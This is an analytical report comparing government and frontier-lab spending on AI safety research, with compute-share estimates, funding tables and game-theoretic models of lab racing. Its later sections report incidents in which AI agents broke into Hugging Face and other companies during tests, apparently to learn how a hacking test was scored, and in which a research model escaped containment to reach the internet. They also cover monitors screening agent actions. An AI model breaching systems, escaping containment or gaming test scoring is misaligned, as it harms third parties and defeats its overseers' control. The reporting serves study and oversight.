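| United Kingdom | Compute roadmap, 2025, and AI plan, October 2026 | Up to £2 billion for computing (total) | About £60 million for the institute (annual). £27 million for the Alignment Project, partly private (one-off) | Computing: to 2030. Institute: 2026 | Yes, under "AI Security" |
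| European Union | AI Continent Action Plan, 2025 | Target of €200 billion, public and private (total) | About €9 million for technical help (one-off) | No common period | Mainly through regulation |
| China | "AI Plus", 2025 | No comparable total | No comparable total | None | Safety is a goal, without a research budget |
| Canada | AI package, April 2024 | C$2.4 billion (total) | C$50 million for a safety institute (total) | Institute: five years | Yes |
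| Singapore | National AI Strategy 2.0, 2023 | More than S$1 billion (total) | S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre (total) | AI money: five years from 2024. Centre: from 2022 | Trust and safety are, more broadly |

The safety figures leave out research funded under other headings, such as interpretability work supported by an ordinary university grant. They also include a lot of testing. The table is therefore better for comparing institutions than for estimating how much each country spends on alignment research.

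Governments that name safety as a priority do not always give it much money. Canada created an institution dedicated to AI safety but put 40 times as much into computing.

### One ratio, counted several ways

Comparing CAISI's budget with federal AI contracts gives a reasonable first estimate of how much the United States spends on safety research for every dollar it spends on AI. The government obligated $7.2 billion to those contracts over about two and a half years, or $2.9 billion a year. CAISI's maximum of $10 million is 0.35% of the annual amount.

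The ratio depends on which contracts are counted and how they are valued. Using the contracts' potential value instead of obligated money raises the annual denominator to $36.7 billion and cuts the ratio to 0.03%. Leaving out defence contracts raises the ratio, because the remaining potential value is only $1.1 billion over the whole period, or about $440 million a year. CAISI's budget is 2.3% of that annual figure.

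The numerator, safety spending, depends just as much on what is counted. NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and some of that work certainly helps people build safer systems. Counting the full amount as safety spending multiplies every ratio by five and a half.

| Public AI money | Amount per year | CAISI only ($10 million) | All NIST AI work ($55 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
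| All AI contracts, potential value | $36.7 billion | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| Genesis Mission, if spent in one year | $5 billion | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| All AI contracts, obligated | $2.9 billion | 0.35% | 1.9% |
| Genesis Mission, if spent over five years | $1 billion | 1% | 5.5% |
| Non-defence AI contracts, potential value | $440 million | 2.3% | 12.5% |

The highest ratio is more than 400 times the lowest, so an advocate can cite the top row to show neglect and an official can cite the bottom row to show commitment. The ratios compare separate funds and are not shares of a single budget, because neither the contracts nor the Genesis money includes CAISI's appropriation.

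The ratio of 0.35% seems the most useful of these for a quick comparison, because it uses money the government has committed and does not count all of NIST's AI work as safety research. But it is probably too low as an estimate of all federal safety research, because it leaves out any DARPA and NSF spending on interpretability, control and robustness. If, for illustration, those agencies spent $50 million a year between them, the ratio would rise to about 2%. As an estimate of alignment research alone, 0.35% could easily be too high, since CAISI does a lot of work on what models can do. If a fifth of its budget went to alignment and no other agency funded any, the ratio would be 0.07%.

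A better estimate would require reading the individual grants. The NSF and DARPA could label each AI award as alignment research, other safety research, capability research or none of these, and publish the totals every year. Some awards would be hard to classify, but even a rough count would reduce uncertainty much more than further debate about CAISI's budget.

The comparison with Britain depends on the same choices. The AI Security Institute's budget equals about 18% of British public AI contracts, while CAISI's equals 0.35% of American ones, which suggests that Britain gives safety about 50 times as much weight. Much of that gap comes from the Pentagon's contracts. If defence is excluded from the American figures and potential contract value is used instead of obligated money, the gap shrinks to about eight times.

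The institutes' own budgets are easier to compare. Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute as the United States does, and more than 50 times as much relative to GDP. If Congress granted the full $27 million that the president requested for CAISI, the British institute would still have about three times as much.

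## How the labs divide compute, staff and publications between safety and capability

Frontier labs probably spend far more on safety research than governments do. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for research and development in 2025. Anthropic reported that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. If the share was the same in 2025, Anthropic spent about $246 million on computing power for safety research, roughly 25 times CAISI's annual budget and three times that of Britain's AI Security Institute.

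The other frontier labs do not appear to have published a comparable share, so nobody can repeat this calculation for them. Outsiders have to rely instead on promises, publications, staff numbers and scorecards. Each of these can make a lab look better or worse than it is, and they sometimes conflict.

### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing measurements of its own research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The compute figures cover a single week, 13 to 20 July, when about 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety. Within the research that AI carried out, safety's share was about 12%.

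Safety here includes alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The share for alignment alone is therefore probably smaller. If a third of the safety compute went to tests for dangerous capabilities, 4% would be left for all other safety work.

The result depends heavily on how Anthropic labelled work that served both safety and capability. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company counted compute as capability work when it advanced both equally, and that it calls its figures conservative for that reason. Suppose a lab uses 6 units of compute mainly for safety, 84 mainly for capability and 10 for work that helps both equally. Anthropic's rule gives a safety share of 6%. Splitting the 10 units evenly would give 11%, and counting them all as safety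 would give 16%.

The rule is not conservative in every case, however. A project that helped safety slightly more than capability would presumably count entirely as safety.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. A researcher who spends a month on a proof may use almost no compute. Anthropic also acknowledges that the industry has no standard method, so another lab's figure could look comparable but be calculated differently.

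One week of data may not be representative for a company that trains very large models. For example, a lab might normally use 100 units of research compute a week, 6 of them for safety. If it starts a training run that adds 50 units of capability work, its safety share drops from 6% to 4%, even though its safety researchers still have 6 units. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which should help distinguish a trend from an unusual week.

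AI-driven work can use at most half of the research compute, because 12% of half already equals the 6% of the total that goes to safety. If it uses a quarter, it contributes three of those six percentage points, and safety gets only 4% of the remaining compute. Safety's share may be higher in AI-driven work because safety researchers hand more of their experiments to Claude than their colleagues do, or because large training runs, which people may still direct, take up most of the remaining compute. Either explanation would fit the figures, so the 12% is weak evidence that further automation would favour safety.

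These numbers are easy to misreport. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". This turns two separate shares into a range, replaces research compute with all compute, and confuses safety research with monitoring, which Anthropic measured separately. In August, an automatic monitor screened the actions of about 30,000 agents on the company's main internal platform before the agents carried them out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000.

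### From research compute to all compute

Anthropic also uses a lot of computing power to serve customers, so safety's share of the total is the 6% multiplied by the share of all compute that goes to research. Two estimates of that research share are available, and both are based on money rather than chip counts.

Epoch AI's figures for 2025 suggest that research accounted for about 60% of Anthropic's spending on compute, or $4.1 billion of $6.8 billion. The $4.1 billion comes from press reports of what Anthropic spent on training models. The other $2.7 billion is Epoch's estimate of the cost of serving customers, based on revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. Epoch treats that whole cost as compute. If so, the 6% of research compute that goes to safety is 3.6% of all compute.

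The 2026 accounts suggest a higher research share. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed an S-1, the registration statement US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. A week later it added financial statements up to the end of September, according to the investor-research firm Sacra. Gan writes that one frontier lab spent at least 73% of its 2026 compute budget on something other than serving paying customers. The lab is presumably Anthropic, since Gan quotes its filing. If all of that spending were for research, safety would get 4.4% of the company's compute.

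| | Epoch AI's 2025 estimate | 2026 accounts, from Gan |
|---|---|---|
| Research as a share of all compute | 60% | 73% |
| Safety as a share of research compute | 6% | 6% |
| Safety as a share of all compute | 3.6% | 4.4% |

Neither result is precise. Epoch calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative. If the cost of providing the service includes more than computing power, the research share for 2025 should be above 60%. In the 2026 figure, "outside paying customers" could include free users and office work, which would make 73% too high as an estimate of research, but "at least" means it could also be too low. Both calculations apply a share from one week in July to spending over a much longer period. But even if research used all of Anthropic's compute, safety's share of the total couldn't exceed 6% on Anthropic's figures.

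Anthropic's safety share is therefore a little below the 5% that Gan's model assumes at the start, which is also about the minimum with which the AI Futures Project would begin its regulation. To reach 5%, the company would have to increase its safety compute by 14% to 39%. Reaching the AI Futures Project's eventual target of 25% would take roughly a sixfold increase. These comparisons are slightly harsh because Anthropic's labelling rule may leave out useful safety work.

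Safety's share of all compute is a poor way to compare the priorities of different labs, because labs with fewer customers use more of their compute for research. From Epoch's data, research took about 79% of compute spending at the Chinese developer Minimax in the first three quarters of 2025, and 95% at its competitor Z.ai in the first half of the year. If Z.ai put 6% of its research compute into safety, safety would get 5.7% of its total, compared with Anthropic's 3.6%. The two companies would be making the same choice between safety and capability, but Z.ai would look much more generous. (Epoch has no separate safety figure for any of these companies.)

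The amount spent can also grow quickly while the share stays steady. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026. That is more than twice Epoch's figure for research compute in all of 2025, although the newer figure presumably includes staff. If even half of it paid for compute, 6% of that half would be about $290 million in six months.

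Whether the amount of safety compute or its share of the total matters more depends on whether safety research has a fixed set of problems to solve. If it does, a lab that doubles its safety compute every year is making good progress even at a constant share. But if each more capable model brings new problems, safety work may have to grow with capability work just to keep up. Gan's model makes the second assumption, so in that model learning about safety depends on the share of compute and not the amount. This is a simplification, and the truth is probably somewhere in between.

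Anthropic could change its division of compute fairly quickly. In the filing, as quoted by Gan, the company describes "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. It also warns that some of its infrastructure may not suit its needs if they change. Gan adds that the company's demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply, so extra compute for safety would usually mean less for a project or customer that wanted it.

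The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. One percentage point of that would be about $8 billion over the life of the commitments.

### Checking a lab's figures

The outside evaluators whom Anthropic plans to admit would also monitor figures like these, though an early example suggests that they could check much more than they could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

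An audit of the safety share would probably run into the same problem. To explain why a project belongs under capability, the auditor might have to describe what it achieves, which competitors would like to know. If the auditor withheld that description, readers would have to trust the auditor's judgment without seeing the project.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more systematic procedure:

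1. The company logs everything it runs on its chips, with details such as who started the job, which data it used and how long it took.
2. AI systems and people classify each job as capability work or something else, and estimate how much compute was idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects chosen at random in proportion to their compute.
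4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

They want companies to make these disclosures where false statements carry penalties, eventually in their financial reports or under a dedicated law. That would be considerably better than a blog post, where Anthropic published its 6% figure.

Dean and Larsen give a hypothetical example of such a disclosure. Capability research takes 64% of compute and other research 4%. Serving customers takes 19%, with another 2% for customer use that later feeds into training. Classifiers that detect misuse take 4%, and 7% is idle. Other research is about 6% of all research, close to Anthropic's figure, but the numbers are illustrative and don't confirm it. Safety's share of compute depends heavily on whether "safety" includes systems that protect a product in use. Adding the misuse classifiers would double that share from 4% to 8%.

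The procedure would tend to understate safety research because it counts work with any positive effect on capability as capability work, which is stricter than Anthropic's rule for ties. Westover and Sheffield (2026) take a similar approach in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather label harmless work as capability than let capability work escape a limit. This makes sense for a cap on capability research, but a lab could greatly increase its safety effort and see almost no change in its published safety share if the new work also made its models slightly better.

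Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. An error of six percentage points would matter little when checking whether capability research had fallen from 64% of compute to 20%, but it would exceed the entire safety research share in their example.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the main Chinese developers do not appear to have published a breakdown like Anthropic's. According to Soni, OpenAI said in September that it would regularly report unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI systems. Those reports will help outsiders see what goes wrong, but they won't show how much OpenAI spends on preventing it.

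### OpenAI's promise of 20%

When OpenAI made its four-year pledge of compute for alignment in July 2023, it set up a Superalignment team to do the work, led by Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for compute and had not come close to providing what it promised, which was 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023.

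This is fairly strong evidence that the team got less compute than it expected, but weaker evidence about whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge as a whole. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory have planned to provide most of the compute later. It could also have counted alignment work by other teams toward the pledge. OpenAI does not seem to have published how much compute had gone to alignment, which would have settled the matter.

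The promise was also much smaller than it sounds, because it referred to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, sets aside 20 for alignment and then doubles its total every year. The lab can keep its promise while alignment's share falls to 10% after one year, 5% after two and 1.25% after four. The share would be even smaller if "over four years" meant that the 20 units were spread across the period rather than available throughout it.

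A pledge reflects a company's intentions when it is made, so it tends to overstate what researchers later receive. A government that wanted to rely on a pledge would need to specify the total that the pledged share is measured against (for instance, research compute in each calendar year) and require a yearly report. Without the report, even people inside the company may disagree about whether it kept the pledge.

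### Counting publications

In 2023, Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. This estimate is often used as evidence that safety is neglected. It is now three years old and has no widely accepted successor. It also covers AI research in general, most of which is done outside the frontier labs, so it does not measure what those labs do.

Much of that research is neither safety nor capability research in the sense used here. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers. Two are about safety, 18 are about making general-purpose models more capable, and 80 apply machine learning to things like crop yields or X-rays. Safety papers make up 2% of the total, but 10% of the safety and capability papers combined. The 2% figure therefore overstates how neglected safety is compared with capability research, at least among published work.

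*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to count the labs' own output. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog between 2016 and 2025, 86 from Anthropic's between 2021 and 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Finke gave the titles to one of Google's Gemini models and asked for the probability that each concerned safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and estimated how the safety share of each company's output had changed over time.

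OpenAI's safety share rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly, while Anthropic's fell steadily. Finke concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023, and that someone who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their recent output might rank them equally.

There are several reasons to doubt this finding. Titles can be misleading, and rounding each title's probability to yes or no loses information. Ten papers that each had a 40% chance of being about safety would count as no safety papers, although about four of them probably were. The study also gives a short blog post the same weight as a project that took a large team a year. Finke notes that the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, so the ranking would be uncertain even if the counts left nothing out.

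Readers found more serious problems when Finke posted the study on a discussion forum. One comment under the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* points out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke did not include. If a company put 20 safety posts and 60 others on its main page, its safety share would seem to be 25%, but another 20 safety posts on a separate site would bring the true share to 40%. If Anthropic used the alignment blog more over time, its measured safety share could even fall while its safety research grew.

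Finke suggests that Anthropic's trend may also be due to the teams behind products such as Claude Code becoming more vocal. In that case, the safety share of the company's posts would fall even if the safety share of its research stayed the same.

Google DeepMind's figure understates safety's share of its frontier research, because the lab also does a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its Gemini models and that it can publish without helping competitors. But a paper index includes many minor results that a company would never post on its front page, so Finke suspects that the DeepMind figure is closer than the other two to the true share of researchers' time.

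All three counts probably have one large error in the opposite direction, which overstates safety's share of research. Labs publish a good deal of their safety research but keep private most of what makes their best models more capable. If a lab completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the capability projects, safety is 10% of its research but 40% of its publications.

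Finke assumed that labs would publish successful capability results after about six months, but a commenter replied that frontier labs rarely share them. If so, a better classifier or a larger sample would not solve the problem, because a lab could raise the safety share of its publications just by withholding more capability results.

Publication counts still show which safety methods outsiders can read about, check and build on, and most of the public benefit depends on that. Finke also reports, from conversations with safety researchers at Google DeepMind, that they seem to find it harder than researchers elsewhere to get resources or permission to publish. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is a reason to investigate any fall in a lab's safety publications.

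### Counting people

There is no reliable public count of safety researchers across the frontier labs that uses a common definition. Such a count should complement the compute figures well, since some safety research takes a lot of thought but little compute. Without one, it is hard to say how Resolution, which plans to have 40 to 80 staff, would compare in size with the teams its founders criticise.

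A count of safety staff would be hard to interpret. One lab might include everyone who tests a model before release and everyone who investigates customers' misuse, while another might include only alignment researchers. An engineer who builds training software for both safety and capability teams could be counted as either or neither. Published counts would probably be too high, because companies like to be seen as responsible.

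Knowing how many people work on safety would help show how much compute each of them has. Suppose 10% of a lab's researchers work on safety and use 6% of its research compute. Each of them then has a little over half as much compute as the average capability researcher. That might be sensible if their work needs less, but it could also mean that they are waiting for chips, as Leike said his team sometimes was.

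A lab can devote a high share of its staff to safety but a much lower share of its budget. Suppose a hypothetical lab spends $4 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on researchers. If safety gets 6% of the compute and 15% of the spending on researchers, it costs $390 million, or 7.8% of the total. Compute costs so much more than staff that hiring more safety researchers raises safety's share of the budget only slightly.

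Headcounts will probably become less informative as AI does more of the research. Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI research and development work, meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight. Two labs with equally large safety teams could get very different amounts of work done if one gave its team many more AI agents, in which case compute would be a better measure than headcount.

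Most companies could easily publish the number of full-time staff in each safety team, with a sentence on what the team does. For some labs, it is unclear whether such a team even exists. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

### The AI Safety Index

The index grades nine companies on their safety practices. Its staff collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. A panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in six areas. The final score is the average of their grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

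| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | No |
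| Mistral | Not included | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The companies' grades are worst in the "existential safety" column, which is the most relevant to alignment research. The reviewers think the companies rely too much on detecting bad behaviour, through interpretability or by reading a model's chain of thought, and do too little to prevent it. Resolution makes a similar complaint, that the labs' methods are reactive.

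The index does not measure how labs divide their resources. Only two of its 37 indicators directly concern safety research. One covers how much technical research the company does, and the other covers how far it supports research by others. The rest include watermarks, user privacy, whistleblowing policies and military contracts. A company could double its alignment budget and its overall grade might hardly change. It could also raise its grade by publishing documents it had already written.

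Ten of the indicators concern sharing information, so the index gives a lot of credit for openness. One is whether the company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Openness is valuable, but grades that depend on it will tend to be too low for a lab that does good research in private, and could be too high for one that writes impressive policies and ignores them. The reviewers acknowledge the second problem and call companies' statements an unreliable guide to their actions.

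Small changes in grade between editions mean little. The latest edition added indicators for major safety incidents and military use, so a company could get a lower grade without changing its behaviour. The panel can also weigh the evidence as it likes within each area.

The reviewers report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models become too dangerous, a change that is easier to verify. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as the voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. The change affects how much safety research influences what a lab releases, and that influence can decline even while the research budget grows.

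The index and Finke's publication counts suggest different conclusions about the two leading companies. Anthropic still has the highest grade, although safety made up a declining share of its posts. OpenAI's grade fell while its share of safety posts rose. These results are compatible because the index covers a company's practices, while Finke counts what it chooses to post on its website. But someone could easily pick whichever indicator suits their argument about either company.

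Finke regards the index as a much better version of his own study. It is more thorough, but four of the nine companies did not answer its survey, and three of those four received an F. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much such a grade reflects neglect rather than secrecy. A government could find out by requiring every frontier lab to report its safety compute and staff using the same definitions.

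## Whether competition between labs and between countries squeezes safety research

If competition pushes labs to neglect safety, a government can't count on them to do enough alignment research. Grants to outside researchers may not help much, because a lab in a hurry can ignore the results. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when competition would lead labs to neglect safety. The events of 2026 show that competition affects what labs promise and how fast they move, but they are much weaker evidence that it affects how much safety research labs do.

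### A market for two labs

Suppose two labs compete for a market worth $100 billion. Each can be hasty or careful, and being careful includes doing plenty of safety research. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one is hasty, it gets $80 billion and the careful lab gets $20 billion. The chance of a disaster that wipes out both labs' profits is 10% if both are careful, and each hasty lab adds 15 percentage points. The table gives their expected profits in billions of dollars.

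| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 15, B gets 60 |
| Lab A is hasty | A gets 60, B gets 15 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

Lab A earns $15 billion more by being hasty, whatever Lab B does. The same is true of Lab B, so both are hasty and each gets $30 billion, although each would get $45 billion if both were careful. The table doesn't include what a disaster would cost everyone else.

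This result depends on the numbers. If one hasty lab raises the chance of disaster to 50%, and a second raises it only to 60%, a lab that rushes alone gets $40 billion on average, less than the $45 billion it gets if both are careful. Neither lab then wants to rush first. But a lab that expects its rival to rush still does better by rushing too, since it gets $20 billion instead of $10 billion. The outcome therefore depends on what each lab expects the other to do.

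Customers can also change the result. If they prefer safe products enough to give the careful lab $60 billion of the market, being careful is more profitable whatever the rival does. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally makes those firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier, however, may invest too little, because other companies get part of the benefit. A frontier lab that sells access to its models is in the supplier's position.

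In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may release products too early when being first is valuable, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's mistakes. Early release becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike.

Finally, a government can change the payoffs. In the original example, a fine of more than $15 billion for hasty development would make careful development the better choice in every case. But the regulator would have to be able to tell a careful lab from a hasty one.

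### What the formal models assume

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs competing for a prize. Labs buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. If there is a disaster, no lab gets the prize and every lab suffers a further loss.

In this model, three parameters determine whether cheap compute is dangerous. α measures how quickly safety improves with compute spent on safety, β measures how quickly performance improves with compute spent on performance, and θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as its performance improves. If the labs are identical, a higher price for compute makes a safe outcome more likely when θ is greater than α/β, and less likely when it is smaller.

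For example, let α and β both be one half, and suppose a lab quadruples the compute it uses for both performance and safety. Its performance doubles. The extra safety work alone would also double the odds that it avoids a disaster. If θ is 2, the better performance divides those odds by four, so overall they halve. If θ is one half, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 40%. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier models, so it is hard to say whether a national strategy that made compute cheaper for every lab would make a disaster more or less likely.

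Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one lab makes a disaster very unlikely, since the lab can then be careful without worrying about its rivals. A smaller subsidy can reduce safety, and often does when the lab is only somewhat more worried about safety than its competitors, partly because the competitors take more risks to keep up. The result for large subsidies assumes that labs care only about winning a fixed prize. A lab that wanted advanced AI as soon as possible for its own sake might spend the subsidy on speed. The results come from computer calculations for many combinations of parameters, not from mathematical proofs.

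*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on the number of companies. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first, and safety, which lowers existential risk but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though success has a negative expected value.

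A firm can rationally stay in a race it expects to lose money on, because if it drops out it still suffers when someone else causes a disaster. Suppose five labs race for a $100 billion prize, with a 40% chance of a disaster that would wipe out the prize and cost each lab $50 billion. A lab with a one-in-five chance of winning expects to gain $12 billion and lose $20 billion, for a net loss of $8 billion. If it quits and the risk stays the same, it expects to lose $20 billion, so it stays in. UChicago Harris (2026) uses this mechanism to explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it.

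In this model, extra resources per firm always bring AI sooner. They can also lower the risk when there are few firms, because each has more to spend on safety, but they raise it when there are many. If one firm convincingly commits to going slower and investing more in safety, its competitors slow down too, and a cautious public project can have the same effect. This is the most favourable result for a government that wants to build its own AI, but it depends on officials staying cautious once they have a project that could win.

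*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to improve their AI, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed that neither controls. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible only once the better of the two systems gets ahead of safety knowledge. The risk then stays the same or grows as the gap widens.

The model has two important thresholds. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the compute model.) The firms' behaviour depends on an average measure of the danger from racing:

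- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by breaking away.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the two-lab example where each lab's choice depended on what it expected.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable but unconditional racing is not.

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At 90% of the maximum speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. With a constant danger of 0.3 whenever AI is ahead of safety, the firms would race at the slower safety speed and be able to pace at the faster one. Faster safety research could therefore provide better methods and also make it easier for competitors to agree to slow down. But the model can't show that competition reduces safety research, because the firms in it don't choose how much to do.

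Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing works only if firms discover each other's progress soon enough. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can't restart. In its model, if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, each wants the other to stop first, and both may continue until there is a disaster.

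Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition matters. In its model, three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a rule that maximised the labs' joint profits, this would take 69 months, and the assumed chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%. If the labs could still race but each had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the chance would fall only to 53.6%.

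Those figures are not evidence that competition makes real labs race, because Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then sets the strength of competition to produce that choice. The comparison between policies is more useful. If the model is roughly right, requiring more safety research does some good during a race, but much less than slowing everyone down.

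People may also become less careful when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The main finding was that falling behind encouraged unsafe choices, which suggests that the second or third lab might be less careful than the leader. But companies have boards, lawyers and safety teams, so their decisions could be quite different.

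### Anthropic's pledge and the attack on Hugging Face

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

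Anthropic's new policy also includes a warning that some future safeguards may be impossible without industry-wide action, as the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) notes. In return, the company promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and allow for outside review.

This is good evidence that competition weakens promises to stop, because the condition is explicitly about competitors. It is not evidence that Anthropic did less safety research, since a company can abandon such a promise while hiring more alignment researchers. Anthropic's first published breakdown of its research compute covers a week in July, so there is no figure from before February to compare it with.

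The attack on Hugging Face in July is harder to interpret. OpenAI's agents broke in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR estimated in its August investigation that about 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how a test of their hacking ability was scored.

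OpenAI was testing for dangerous capabilities when the attack happened, which is a form of safety research. The attack shows that the company's containment was not good enough for the systems it was testing. It is unclear whether the containment would have been better without pressure from rivals. Perhaps OpenAI hurried, or perhaps nobody there realised what the agents could do.

Other companies then disclosed similar failures. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse attacked another company after a set-up mistake in a test by the security firm Irregular. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal.

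Four companies had the same kind of failure, so the failures probably had some cause in common. That cause could be competition, or the whole industry's inexperience with containing agents like these. Google's delay in disclosing its incident is a more specific concern. If Google knew about the incident at the time, warning other labs might have helped them find their own mistakes sooner. Competition gives companies more reason to hide embarrassing accidents, though they would have reasons to do so without it.

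### The pauses from August to December

The labs also slowed down several times in the second half of 2026, at some cost to themselves.

| Company and month | What it stopped or delayed | Duration | What happened to safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | More monitoring and alignment work |
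| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Tests and repairs of its containment |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date in the announcement | Researchers' concerns caused the delay |
| Anthropic, November | Early training of its next model | Six weeks | Technical staff moved to safety, security and alignment |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new advanced models | No date in the announcement | Safety and security work to catch up |

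In August, OpenAI said that tighter security had caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A new monitoring system added an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference it covered (running models, as opposed to training them). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach* reports that OpenAI also expanded its alignment work on deception, unauthorised actions and models that cheat to get rewards. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes this as a shift of resources towards safety.

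OpenAI paused training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found ways out. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

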